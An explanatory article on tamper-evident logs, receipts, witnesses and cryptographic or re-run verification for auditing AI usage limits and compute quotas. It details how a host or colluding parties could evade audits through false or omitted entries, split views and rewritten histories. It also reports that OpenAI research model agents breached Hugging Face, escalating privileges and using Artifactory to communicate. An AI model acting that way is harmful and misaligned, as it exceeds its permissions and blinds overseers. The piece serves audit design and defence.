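A limit needs one log for changes to the rule and another for use. Each entry in the first log should give the old value, the new value, the unit, any weights, who approved the change, when it was entered and when it takes effect. If the old standard limit is set at 100, the entry for Claude Code's weekly limit in September 2026 would have shown a change from 150 to 125, entered on 29 August, effective on 14 September and approved by a named manager. Earlier entries would have shown the standard limit of 100 and the boost of 13 May, so readers could have calculated both of Anthropic's percentages.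 Each extension of the boost would also have had its own entry, whereas Anthropic changed the end date on its help page.

The usage log has one entry per call, with the account, the time, the units charged and the gate's decision. Checking a refusal requires both this log and the log of rule changes. Suppose the usage log shows that the gate refused an account's 46th request in a minute, although the customer was promised 50. If the log of rule changes shows that an administrator lowered the cap to 45 that morning, the gate worked correctly, and the remaining question is whether the administrator had permission to make the change.

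The two logs also have different readers. The log of rule changes for a public subscription plan might gain a few entries a year, and the provider could publish all of it. A usage log can grow by millions of entries a day and contains private information, so each customer should see only their own part.

### A chain of four entries

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. If H is the hash function, *e*₁ to *e*₄ are the entries and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

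*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃), *h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *e*₄).

Suppose a host with a monthly quota of 150 units logs four jobs of 40, 25, 60 and 30 units, for a total of 155. To hide the excess, someone later changes the second entry from 25 to 5. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy hash: multiply the previous hash by 10, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder.

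| Entry | Original units | Original hash | Edited units | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 37 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 36 |
| 4 | 30 | 62 | 30 | 2 |

If the editor changes only the number of units, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 17 at the second entry, where the log still has 37. If the editor also replaces the 37, the mismatch moves to the third entry. The editor has to replace every hash from the second entry to the end before the log shows 135 units with no mismatch. The only remaining trace is the final hash, which is now 2 instead of 62, and only someone who kept the 62 somewhere else can notice.

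With the toy hash, the editor could restore the 62 by changing the last job to 90 units. SHA-256 makes such a compensating edit infeasible, so one stored 32-byte value is enough to detect a change anywhere in the history before it.

### A tree of eight entries

A customer who wants to check one early entry in a hash chain against the final hash needs every later entry too, including those of other customers. A Merkle tree, the structure that CoIn uses for hidden reasoning, avoids this problem. With eight entries and a final hash, or root, called *R*, it looks like this:

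```
                    R
            /               \
        h1234               h5678
        /    \              /    \
     h12      h34        h56      h78
     / \      / \        / \      / \
   h1   h2  h3   h4    h5   h6  h7   h8
```

Suppose a customer has the third entry, *e*₃, and a copy of the root. The host proves that the entry is in the log by sending three hashes, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The customer then works up the tree:

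1. Hash *e*₃ to get *h*₃, and compute *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄).
2. Compute *h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄).
3. Compute H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈) and compare the result with *R*.

If they match, the entry was in the tree when the host computed the root. This is called an inclusion proof. The customer doesn't see the other seven entries. Each entry includes a random number, as in a commitment, so that no one can guess the entry from its hash.

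Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. To check one call in a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion), a customer needs 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes with SHA-256.

An inclusion proof for one entry doesn't show that the host kept all the earlier ones when the log grew. For this a reader needs a consistency proof, which shows that an older log is a prefix of a newer one, with the same entries in the same order and any new ones at the end. Suppose an auditor kept the root when the log had six entries and now receives the root for eight. The host sends *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, and the auditor makes two calculations:

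- H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆) should equal the old root.
- H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈)) should equal the new root.

If the host had edited the second entry in the meantime, *h*₁₂₃₄ would have changed. The host would need the old value for the first calculation and the new value for the second, but the auditor uses the same value in both.

These proofs are the basis of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify the proofs in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the mechanism could log any kind of binary data. A consistency proof in their standard has at most one more hash than the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up, so the billion-entry log needs at most 31. The standard also puts one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in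 front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise, a dishonest host could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as an entry and give a valid proof that it was in the log.

Certificate Transparency also shows how slowly a log can reveal a change. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. The log may serve a signed root that is up to one delay old. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a wrongly issued certificate can therefore be used for twice the delay before anyone can find it in the log. If a log of quota changes worked this way with a 24-hour delay, an administrator could raise a compute quota and use the extra compute for two days before outsiders saw the entry.

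Someone still has to read the log and recognise the wrong entry. A website's owner can do this for certificates because it knows which ones it ordered. For quotas, a customer or regulator can do it if it knows which changes it agreed to.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI with a prototype that publishes a model's test results in a transparency log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When a provider later loads a model to serve users, protected software compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. A gate could check its rule against a log in the same way and refuse to apply an unlogged limit, provided the host cannot replace the software that makes the comparison.

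### Why the holder of the signing key can start again

A host usually signs the latest hash or root together with the time and the number of entries. The signature stops outsiders from forging a log in the host's name, but the host or anyone else with the signing key can still edit an old entry, recalculate every hash that depends on it and sign the result. An ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second, so rebuilding even a log with a billion entries would take only minutes.

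If a host rewrites its log and signs it again, the new signatures are as valid as the old ones. If a reader kept the old signed root and the host cannot supply a consistency proof between it and the new one, the two signatures are evidence against the host. If nobody kept the old root, the old history is gone. Readers therefore have to save signed roots. They also have to compare them with each other, because a host could show different logs to different people.

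### Keys that the machine erases

Engineers worked on the problem of stolen keys long before AI services existed. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that an attacker might capture. They wanted to stop the attacker from reading log entries made before the capture, and from changing or destroying them undetected.

Their method uses a message authentication code, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. The machine uses a new key for each entry and derives it from the previous key with a one-way function. *Even More Practical Secure Logging* gives the usual construction:

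*K*ₜ₊₁ = H(*K*ₜ)

The machine erases each key after deriving the next one from it. A trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every log entry.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just before entry 1,000. The intruder finds *K*₁₀₀₀ but cannot run the hash function backwards to get *K*₅₀₀, so they cannot compute a valid code for an altered entry 500. They can still write anything from entry 1,000 onwards. Bellare and Yee studied this protection of earlier entries, called forward security, in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998).

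A scheme with shared secret keys is awkward for public auditing, because anyone who can check the codes can also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that people can verify a log without being able to forge entries. In a key-evolving signature scheme, for example, the public key can stay the same for years while the machine replaces its private key every hour and erases the old one. Any customer can then check the signatures, and someone who steals today's private key cannot sign an entry for yesterday.

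This protection depends on the machine erasing its old keys. If it does, an administrator who turns dishonest in June cannot recover the keys from May. But a provider that planned to cheat from the start could copy each key before erasing it and later rewrite any entry. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey says that such a log is useful only if the machine behaves honestly when it records each entry. Evolving keys therefore protect an honest provider from a later intruder, a disgruntled employee or an AI agent with stolen permissions, but they protect customers from the provider only if the provider doesn't control the logging machine.

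More direct options include putting tamper-resistant hardware in each logging machine, or sending every entry to a trusted remote server as soon as the machine creates it. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes* (2012) mentions both but says both have drawbacks. One obvious drawback of the remote server is that entries wait on the local machine whenever the connection fails.

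### A log cut short

An intruder who cannot rewrite old entries may still be able to delete the newest ones. If someone removes the last 100 entries from a log of 1,000, the remaining 900 form a valid chain. If the log uses evolving keys, the intruder cannot continue it from entry 901, because the machine has already erased the key for that entry, but can pretend that logging stopped at entry 900. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* lists detecting such truncation as one of the requirements for a secure log.

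If log entries are numbered in sequence, deleting some from the middle leaves a gap, such as entry 450 followed by entry 500. Deleting the most recent entries leaves no gap, so only someone who has seen a higher number can detect it. For example, a customer with a signed confirmation of entry 950 can prove that a log ending at 900 is incomplete.

Regular empty entries can help reveal deletions when no customer has such a confirmation. If the machine writes an entry every hour, even when nobody uses the service, and the latest entry at 9 a.m. is from 2 a.m., either logging failed or someone deleted seven entries. Laurie and colleagues similarly require a certificate log that receives no submissions during a merge delay to sign its unchanged root again with a fresh timestamp. An intruder can forge the missing entries if the machine always signs with the same key, but not if it changes the key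 every hour and erases the old one.

The host can fake log entries if it has kept copies of the keys, so a regulator needs timestamps from a source that the host doesn't control. The host could send its latest hash every hour to an independent timestamping service, which signs the hash and the time. If the host later claims that the log ended at 2 a.m., the service's 8 a.m. signature on a later hash contradicts that claim. The service can't restore deleted entries because it never sees them.

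Independent timestamps also help guard against backdating. If a provider says it approved a rule change on 29 August, but the earliest independent timestamp covering the entry is from 20 September, the provider could have written the entry after customers complained. A timestamp proves only that an entry existed by a certain time, so it is worth little unless the provider obtains it promptly.

### AWS CloudTrail in practice

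AWS runs a widely available log with this kind of protection. CloudTrail records the commands that people and programs issue in a customer's AWS account, and delivers the log files to a storage folder, or "bucket", that the customer chooses. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an optional check of whether anyone has changed or deleted a file since delivery. The system is a hash chain with one link an hour:

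1. CloudTrail computes the SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour it creates a digest file, which lists the log files from the last hour and their hashes.
3. It signs the digest with a private key and puts the digest in the same bucket as the logs, in a separate folder.

According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, each digest's signature covers its end time, storage location and hash, as well as the previous digest's signature. Someone who changed one log file would therefore need new signatures for that hour and every hour since. CloudTrail signs with a different private key in each AWS region, and customers download the matching public keys from AWS.

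CloudTrail delivers a digest even if the account was inactive for the whole hour. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives an example of such a digest, with an empty list of log files. A customer can use the empty list to show that no log files arrived in that hour. A missing digest leaves a visible break in the chain of digests.

AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* states that validation is on by default for new trails (configured log deliveries) created in the web console. This setting only makes CloudTrail produce digests, and someone still has to run the check. The standard tool works backwards from the newest digest. It checks only log files that a digest lists, so it ignores a false log file that someone has added to the bucket.

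In a sample report that AWS publishes, 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid. The log file count is misleading because the tool cannot check files listed in an invalid digest. The sample shows no log files for the hour the invalid digest covers, so the 63 apparently leaves them out.

An administrator can also turn validation off. If someone disables it at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January, CloudTrail never creates digests for the files delivered in between, and the first new digest has no link to the old chain. An auditor can see the eight-day gap but cannot tell whether anyone edited the logs from that period. AWS warns that digests may also arrive out of order after a delivery problem, which can make the chain temporarily appear broken. A gap is a good reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of tampering until AWS has had time to redeliver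 the missing files.

The customer controls the bucket and AWS controls the signing key, so how much the check is worth depends on who suspects whom:

| Who checks | Whom they suspect | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| AWS customer | Its own employee, an intruder or an AI agent that can write to the bucket | Strong for files already delivered, because the suspect cannot forge AWS's signature |
| AWS customer | AWS | Weak, because AWS writes the logs and could sign a false history |
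| Regulator | An AI developer that rents machines from AWS | Useful if AWS is independent of the developer and logging stayed on |

In the second case, a customer can copy each digest and its signature to storage outside AWS. AWS could not then replace the old history unnoticed, though it could still have delivered a false log originally. In the third case, the regulator would also have to work out how much computation the commands logged by CloudTrail represent, and check whether the developer owns other machines that AWS has no record of.

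### Legal logging duties in the EU

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the systems once they are on the market and in operation.

This duty doesn't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

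Article 19 of the Act also separately requires providers to keep the logs, starting on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement for Annex III*. Article 26(6) will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to Ben, who writes for the software vendor Grepture. Six months could be too short for a dispute about a small cut in a limit, because a single subscriber can take a year or more to detect the cut.

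Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require tamper-evident logs or mention hashes, signatures, append-only storage or any other protection against editing, so a plain text file that an administrator can change would seem to satisfy it. It doesn't specifically cover usage limits either, and would rarely require a provider to record a cut to a subscriber's weekly allowance. Its closest requirement is that logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, include the start and end of each use. An inspector could count uses from such a log, but would have to trust that whoever kept it had not altered it.

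### False and missing entries

Even the best log protects only what the host entered. A host under a compute quota could run a 100-unit job but log it as 80 units. The hash would cover the false entry, the inclusion proof would confirm that it is in the log, and the evolving keys would prevent anyone from changing it later, so an auditor who checked all the cryptography would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a provider could enter a limit of 150 in the log of rule changes but set the gate to 125.

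A host can also leave a job out of the log by running it on a path that writes no entry. Sequence numbers don't reveal this, because only entries that reach the log get a number. The hourly entries continue as usual, and every consistency proof succeeds, since the job was never in the older or newer version of the log.

A tamper-evident log makes false entries riskier for the host, because it has to choose the false figure when it writes the entry, before it knows which customers keep their own records or which jobs an inspector will examine. If a customer later proves that a job logged as 80 units took 100, the host cannot correct the entry without leaving detectable evidence of the change. If the host omits a job entirely, the log contains no figure to contradict, so an inspector can find the job only from evidence outside the log.

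## Copies and receipts held by other parties

Evidence from outside a host's log usually comes from other parties' records. A customer's own list of calls, a broker's invoice or a root hash that a regulator saved earlier can contradict the host's log, but only if the host cannot change that record to match.

### When two records count as one

Many companies back up their logs to a second data center, which protects against a fire. But if one administrator can write to both places, the same script can change an entry from 25 units to 5 in each, so the log and its backup count as one record for detecting alterations. The same is true if two people run the two systems but one can reset the other's password, or if an AI agent holds the keys to both. If an insider has a 10% chance of altering any one record unnoticed, the chance of altering two unnoticed is 1% if the records are independent, but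 still 10% if they share an administrator.

An independent archive, like a tamper-evident log, preserves any false figure the host sends it. A second record can reveal a false original entry only if its figure comes from a source other than the host.

| Second record | Can the host alter it later? | Can it expose a false original entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup under the same administrator | Yes | No |
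| Copy in an independent archive | No | No |
| Customer's own count | No | Yes, for the visible tokens in that customer's calls |
| Another company's signed record that a call took place | No | Yes, if the host left the call out |

The records also need something in common, such as a call number and a unit, or nobody can match them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two companies with separate administrators held records of the same events. Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

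Hugging Face could tell from its records what the agents had done on its machines, but not which model it was dealing with. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents got in through a malicious dataset, gained higher privileges and moved through internal systems.

OpenAI's records provided the intruder's missing identity. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that was taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation under reduced safeguards. Its technical report also described how agents used a software-package store called Artifactory to communicate with each other in May, and how agents compromised the store and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed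 several warning signs of this kind.

The two companies could check each other only where their records overlapped, which was on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had no records to compare with OpenAI's account of events in May. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, but an investigator who gets the logs from the company under investigation generally cannot tell from those logs alone whether any are missing. OpenAI has since revised its account. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several updates, including one about limited use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that such changes are harmless if the company dates them but dangerous if it makes them silently. OpenAI could not edit Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, so that disclosure remains a fixed reference even when OpenAI's account changes.

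### Split views

Outside copies are less useful if the host gives different readers different logs. A host with a monthly quota of 150 units could show the regulator a log that adds up to 135 and show its customers another that adds up to 155. Each customer would find their own jobs in the second log, and the regulator would find a total below the quota in the first. Merkle proofs would verify for both logs, because each proof covers only one log.

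Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) call this a split view in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. They distinguish it from a rollback, in which the operator replays an older, once-valid state of the log. They write that detecting either with an ordinary log requires parties other than the operator, such as readers who compare what they saw or independent witnesses.

Two readers can compare their logs by exchanging the latest signed root each received and the number of entries it covers, which engineers call gossip. If the roots differ but cover the same number of entries, the host has signed two histories, and anyone can verify both signatures. If one log is longer, the readers ask the host for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce if the histories conflict. A host that splits its log must permanently prevent the two groups of readers from comparing roots, because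 every later root will differ too.

Which readers compare their logs matters more than how many comparisons they make. Suppose the host shows one log to 999 customers and a different one to the regulator. A random pair of these 1,000 readers has a 1 in 500 chance of including the regulator, so 100 random comparisons have an 18% chance of exposing the split. A single comparison between the regulator and any customer would certainly expose it, so the regulator should make that comparison itself, over a connection that the host doesn't run.

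Users also need to be sure that they are reading the right log. A provider could run two copies of its log service, write to one and show users the other, and each copy would pass inspection. CORDE, a system built by Shiina and colleagues to record every disclosure of a user's data to outsiders, addresses this by using a public key as the log's name. The user checks that the AI service writes to the log with that key, and later that the records they read are signed by the same log.

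### How many witnesses must be honest

Most readers won't compare roots themselves, but witnesses can do it for them. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed. When the host presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so customers' data stay private. Readers accept a root only if at least *k* of the *n* witnesses have signed it.

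To maintain two conflicting histories, the host needs *k* signatures for each, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness will sign only one of them. With *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* must therefore have signed both. The host fails as long as fewer witnesses than that are dishonest, which means that at least

2(*n* − *k*) + 1

must be honest. For five witnesses, this gives:

| Signatures required | Honest witnesses needed | Witnesses that can be offline |
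|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

If a history needs signatures from four of five witnesses, a host with two dishonest witnesses cannot get two conflicting histories signed. The dishonest witnesses will sign both, but each history still needs two honest signatures, and the three honest witnesses will each sign only one history. With three dishonest witnesses, each history needs only one honest signature, so the host can show each history to a different honest witness.

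Requiring signatures from only three of the five witnesses gives little protection against a split view, because one dishonest witness can defeat it. Requiring all five gives the most protection, but any witness can then halt the log by going offline or refusing to sign. Witnesses should also date their signatures, because the signatures on an old root remain valid and a host could use that root for a rollback.

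These figures assume that the witnesses are independent. Five witnesses on servers that the host administers count as one, like the two backups. Even honest witnesses confirm only that the log has a single history, so its entries could still be false.

### What random checks of receipts are worth

Customers can hold evidence of individual log entries. After each call, the provider sends the customer a signed receipt listing the call number, the time, the units charged and the version of the rule that applied. If the provider later changes the log entry, it will no longer match the receipt.

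Nobody has to check every receipt. An auditor who compares each one with the host's log with a probability of 1% will find at least one of *m* altered entries with a probability of

1 − 0.99^*m*.

The chance of catching the host is 26% if it alters 30 entries, 63% if it alters 100, and 95% if it alters 300. These chances don't depend on the total number of entries. In a log of 10 million entries, 300 is 0.003%, so a host that understates its total use by even a small percentage through many small edits will almost certainly get caught.

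It could alter a few very large jobs instead. Ten altered entries have only a 10% chance of detection, and ten jobs of 1,000 units add up to more than 300 jobs of 10 units. To counter this, the auditor can make the chance of a check proportional to the job size on the receipt. At 0.1% per unit, a 10-unit job still has a 1% chance of being checked, but a 1,000-unit job is certain to be checked.

All of this depends on the host not knowing who checks. If 1% of customers check all their receipts and the rest check none, the average checking rate is still 1%. But a host that can recognize the careful customers will alter only the other customers' entries, and the chance of detection is then zero however many entries it alters. Recognizing careful customers may not be hard, since they download usage reports, ask for proofs, install audit software or have an address at a regulator. Even if the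 host can identify only nine out of ten checkers, the effective rate drops to about 0.1%, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 alterations falls from 95% to 26%.

The auditor should therefore choose receipts from all customers, after the host has committed to its log. This requires software that stores receipts automatically, even for people who never intend to look at them.

### TokenProv

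A single receipt isn't enough when a request passes through several companies. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes TokenProv, a protocol for AI agents that reach their models through a broker. The user's bill depends on three parties. The harness is the program that runs the agent and decides when to call a model. The broker picks a provider for each call, and the provider runs the model.

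In the paper's example, a user authorizes at most two calls to one model, to draft and check a summary. The harness could add a third call. The broker could send a call to a cheaper model or bill the same call twice, and the provider could overstate the tokens. TokenProv deals with these possibilities in six steps:

1. The user signs an authorization, which names the permitted providers, models and pricing rules and sets limits on tokens, call attempts, retries and spending. Later records refer to its hash, so nobody can substitute a more generous one.
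2. The harness gives every call a new number and signs a record of its start. A retry gets its own number but stays linked to the failed attempt, so that it counts toward the retry limit.
3. Both sides sign each handoff. The harness signs what it passes to the broker, and the broker countersigns. The broker and the provider do the same, and their handoff fixes the version of the price list before the model runs. Each side keeps a copy.
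4. The provider signs a receipt for every call it accepted. The receipt has separate counts for newly processed input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output, and it states the charge.
5. The broker and the harness sign the final bill, and an append-only ledger stores it with a hash that covers all the evidence.
6. An auditor then selects bills at random, or takes up a user's complaint. The auditor matches accepted calls to receipts one to one, recomputes the charges, and compares the total with the bill the user kept and with the spending limit the user signed.

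The matching in step 6 catches a fraud that separate checks of each receipt would miss. Say two calls cost 30 and 50 cents. A dishonest broker drops the 30-cent receipt and submits the other one twice, so the bill comes to $1.00 instead of 80 cents. Both receipts have genuine signatures and add up to the billed total. But the provider accepted two calls, and the bill has two receipts for one of them and none for the other. If a broker leaves a call out entirely, anyone who kept the signed handoff can send it to the auditor.

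TokenProv is useful for usage caps because the customer signs the rule. A broker or provider cannot raise the spending limit without the customer's key. TokenProv offers much less protection against a provider that cuts a customer off too early, because a call the provider never accepted needs no receipt and leaves the bill correct.

### Costs, attacks and collusion in the TokenProv tests

Du and colleagues tested TokenProv with five open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each request consisted of eight model calls. While a request was running, the protocol took 54 to 66 milliseconds on average, less than half a percent of the request's total time. Storing and auditing the evidence brought the protocol's total to about 152 milliseconds for the smallest model. Throughput ranged from 94.4% to 107.4% of an unprotected system's. Extra work can't make a system faster, so much of that spread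 must be noise from the shared machines. Storage may be the bigger burden, since at about 140 KiB of evidence per request, a service with a million requests a day would accumulate roughly 143 GB daily.

The attack test had 100 episodes with up to 16 attempts each. The simulated attacker learned which check had failed and could try again with new, valid signatures. The attacks included duplicate receipts, missing receipts, false totals and unauthorized models. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts and accepted all 100 honest bills.

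A simple log that only authenticates individual records accepted the first attack in every episode. But an improved baseline, which checks two-sided handoffs and exact matching, also rejected all 1,600. The result is therefore good evidence for those two features, but little evidence of what the rest of TokenProv adds. It also depends on an honest party having kept records, since the attacker could not alter the user's authorization or the handoffs that others had saved.

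The collusion tests show what happens without such a person:

| Who colluded | What they did | False records accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Broker and provider | Mixed evidence from different calls | 0 of 500 |
| Harness and broker | Hid a call | 500 of 500 |
| All three | Submitted a consistent false history | 500 of 500 |

The broker and provider failed because the harness still had a signed handoff that contradicted them. In the other two tests, no contradictory handoff reached the auditor. TokenProv's reliance on an honest third party is a serious limitation for ordinary users of AI services. When someone uses a provider's own chat website, one company acts as provider, broker and harness, so there is no third party.

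TokenProv also assumes that the ledger shows everyone the same history, so the ledger needs its own protection against split views. Evidence must also arrive by a deadline. If it doesn't, the audit is incomplete, which is a weaker result than a finding of fraud.

The largest assumption is that the token counts are accurate. The full design requires the provider to prove, or to attest with protected hardware, that the counts came from running the named model. The prototype does neither. Its main tests relied on the provider's signed receipts. Its separate proofs, which took about 148 milliseconds per call, covered the charge calculation and the match with the request, but not the model's execution. A provider that consistently recorded 500 hidden reasoning tokens when the model had produced 400 could still pass.

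The prototype showed that proofs can be generated after the request. The provider commits in the receipt to the data behind a proof and generates the proof only if an auditor asks for it. For eight calls, this reduced the protocol's work during the request from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. Deferral is more valuable for proofs of the model's computation, which take far more compute to generate.

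### Proving that the computation took place

Hoque and colleagues listed cryptographic proofs among the remedies for inflated token counts. A provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then produces a proof that those weights generated the output tokens from the input of a given call. Checking the proof takes milliseconds to about a minute, depending on the system, and does not require running the model.

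*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover translates the model's calculations into equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must give an answer consistent with the previous one. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a prover who started with a false total will almost certainly fail in one of them. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table.

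Generating a proof takes much more computation than verifying one. The computation required has fallen quickly, though the figures below are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and settings.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, up to 270 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
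| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 seconds | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | Solberg |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens takes. At public prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Few customers would pay that for every call. Proving a random 1% of calls would cost about 16 cents per million tokens served and add 41% to 50% to the provider's computing time.

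Sable's proofs cover every generated token and the rule for when the model stops, so they also confirm the number of tokens in a call. But the proofs are large (135 MiB for 4,096 tokens) and reveal some information about the model. About 20,000 of them would leak a provider's secret weights, so for now the system suits open models.

Sable also proves the computation of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary too much for an exact proof. On one set of texts, the integer and standard versions ranked the same next token highest in 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the integer version to its customers for the proof to apply to the output they receive.

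FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 MB. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and a truncated reply passes as a valid shorter one. This would let a host under a compute quota deliver 1,000 tokens and prove only 500.

### Re-running a sample

A cheaper method is to run some of the calls again on a trusted machine and compare the results. The results will often differ even if the provider was honest, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, since each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. An AI server changes the order depending on how many requests it is processing at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks,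 and everything after that word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random word choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. The verifier feeds the provider's whole answer to a trusted copy of the model, which computes at each position what it would have chosen next, given the provider's text so far. Both sides use the same random seed. For each possible token *i*, the verifier calculates

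*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and *g*ᵢ is noise derived from the seed. The token with the highest *z* should be the provider's token. If it isn't, the verifier records the gap between the two.

If the trusted copy scores "seven" at 8.20 and the provider's "eight" at 8.18, the gap is probably due to rounding. If "eight" scored only 5.10, the provider probably used another model, another setting or made-up text. Over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, but a 1,000-token answer could still contain up to 20 mismatches, so a test that required identical text would reject nearly every honest answer of that length.

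The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. It runs the approved model on approved hardware, measures the average gap, and flags only answers outside the normal range. With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a cheaper version with 4-bit weights after 300 tokens. The tolerance has to be wider if providers can use several types of GPU. Detection could then take a few thousand tokens, and for one model the verifier had trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

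Checking a finished answer is also faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues report three to five times the throughput. Re-running 1% of calls would therefore take 0.2% to 0.3% of the original computing, less than a hundredth of what it would take to prove the same calls with Sable.

The verifier needs the model's weights and the complete text, including any hidden reasoning. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it trusts with the weights can do the job. The provider also shouldn't choose the seed, because it might try many seeds and keep the one that led to the longest reasoning, and every token would still pass verification.

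Several groups are trying to make the tolerance unnecessary. *Vosti* (2026) defines an AI service as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and random state always give bit-for-bit identical scores, however busy the server is. It also describes a system built to meet this definition. *CoRun* (2026) compared requests run alone with the same requests run in a batch of 32. All 32 prompts gave identical results on each of three models, although the answers were at most eight tokens long. An auditor with matching hardware and software could require an exact match from systems like these.

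*LLM-42* (2026) offers determinism only for selected requests, such as audits, to avoid slowing down the rest. This would be risky for checking a dishonest host. If a request must be marked in advance to be handled deterministically, the host knows which calls somebody may re-run and can behave well only on those. The service would have to treat every call the same way to keep secret which calls may be checked.

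### When customer and host both want a lower figure

Receipts work well in billing disputes because the two sides want opposite things, so a figure both have signed is probably about right. A legal compute quota removes this conflict. If a customer with a quota of 100 units uses 125, the customer wants the record to show 100, and the host has reason to agree because it wants to keep a good customer and stay out of trouble.

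Two colluding parties can both sign a false receipt for 100 units. The signatures will be genuine, the receipt will match the log, and witnesses will confirm that the log has only one history. Or the parties can leave the extra job out altogether, so there is no call number or receipt for an auditor to select. Proofs and re-runs don't help, because they confirm only the calls that somebody submits. In the last row of the TokenProv collusion test, which covers this situation, the auditor accepted all 500 false histories.

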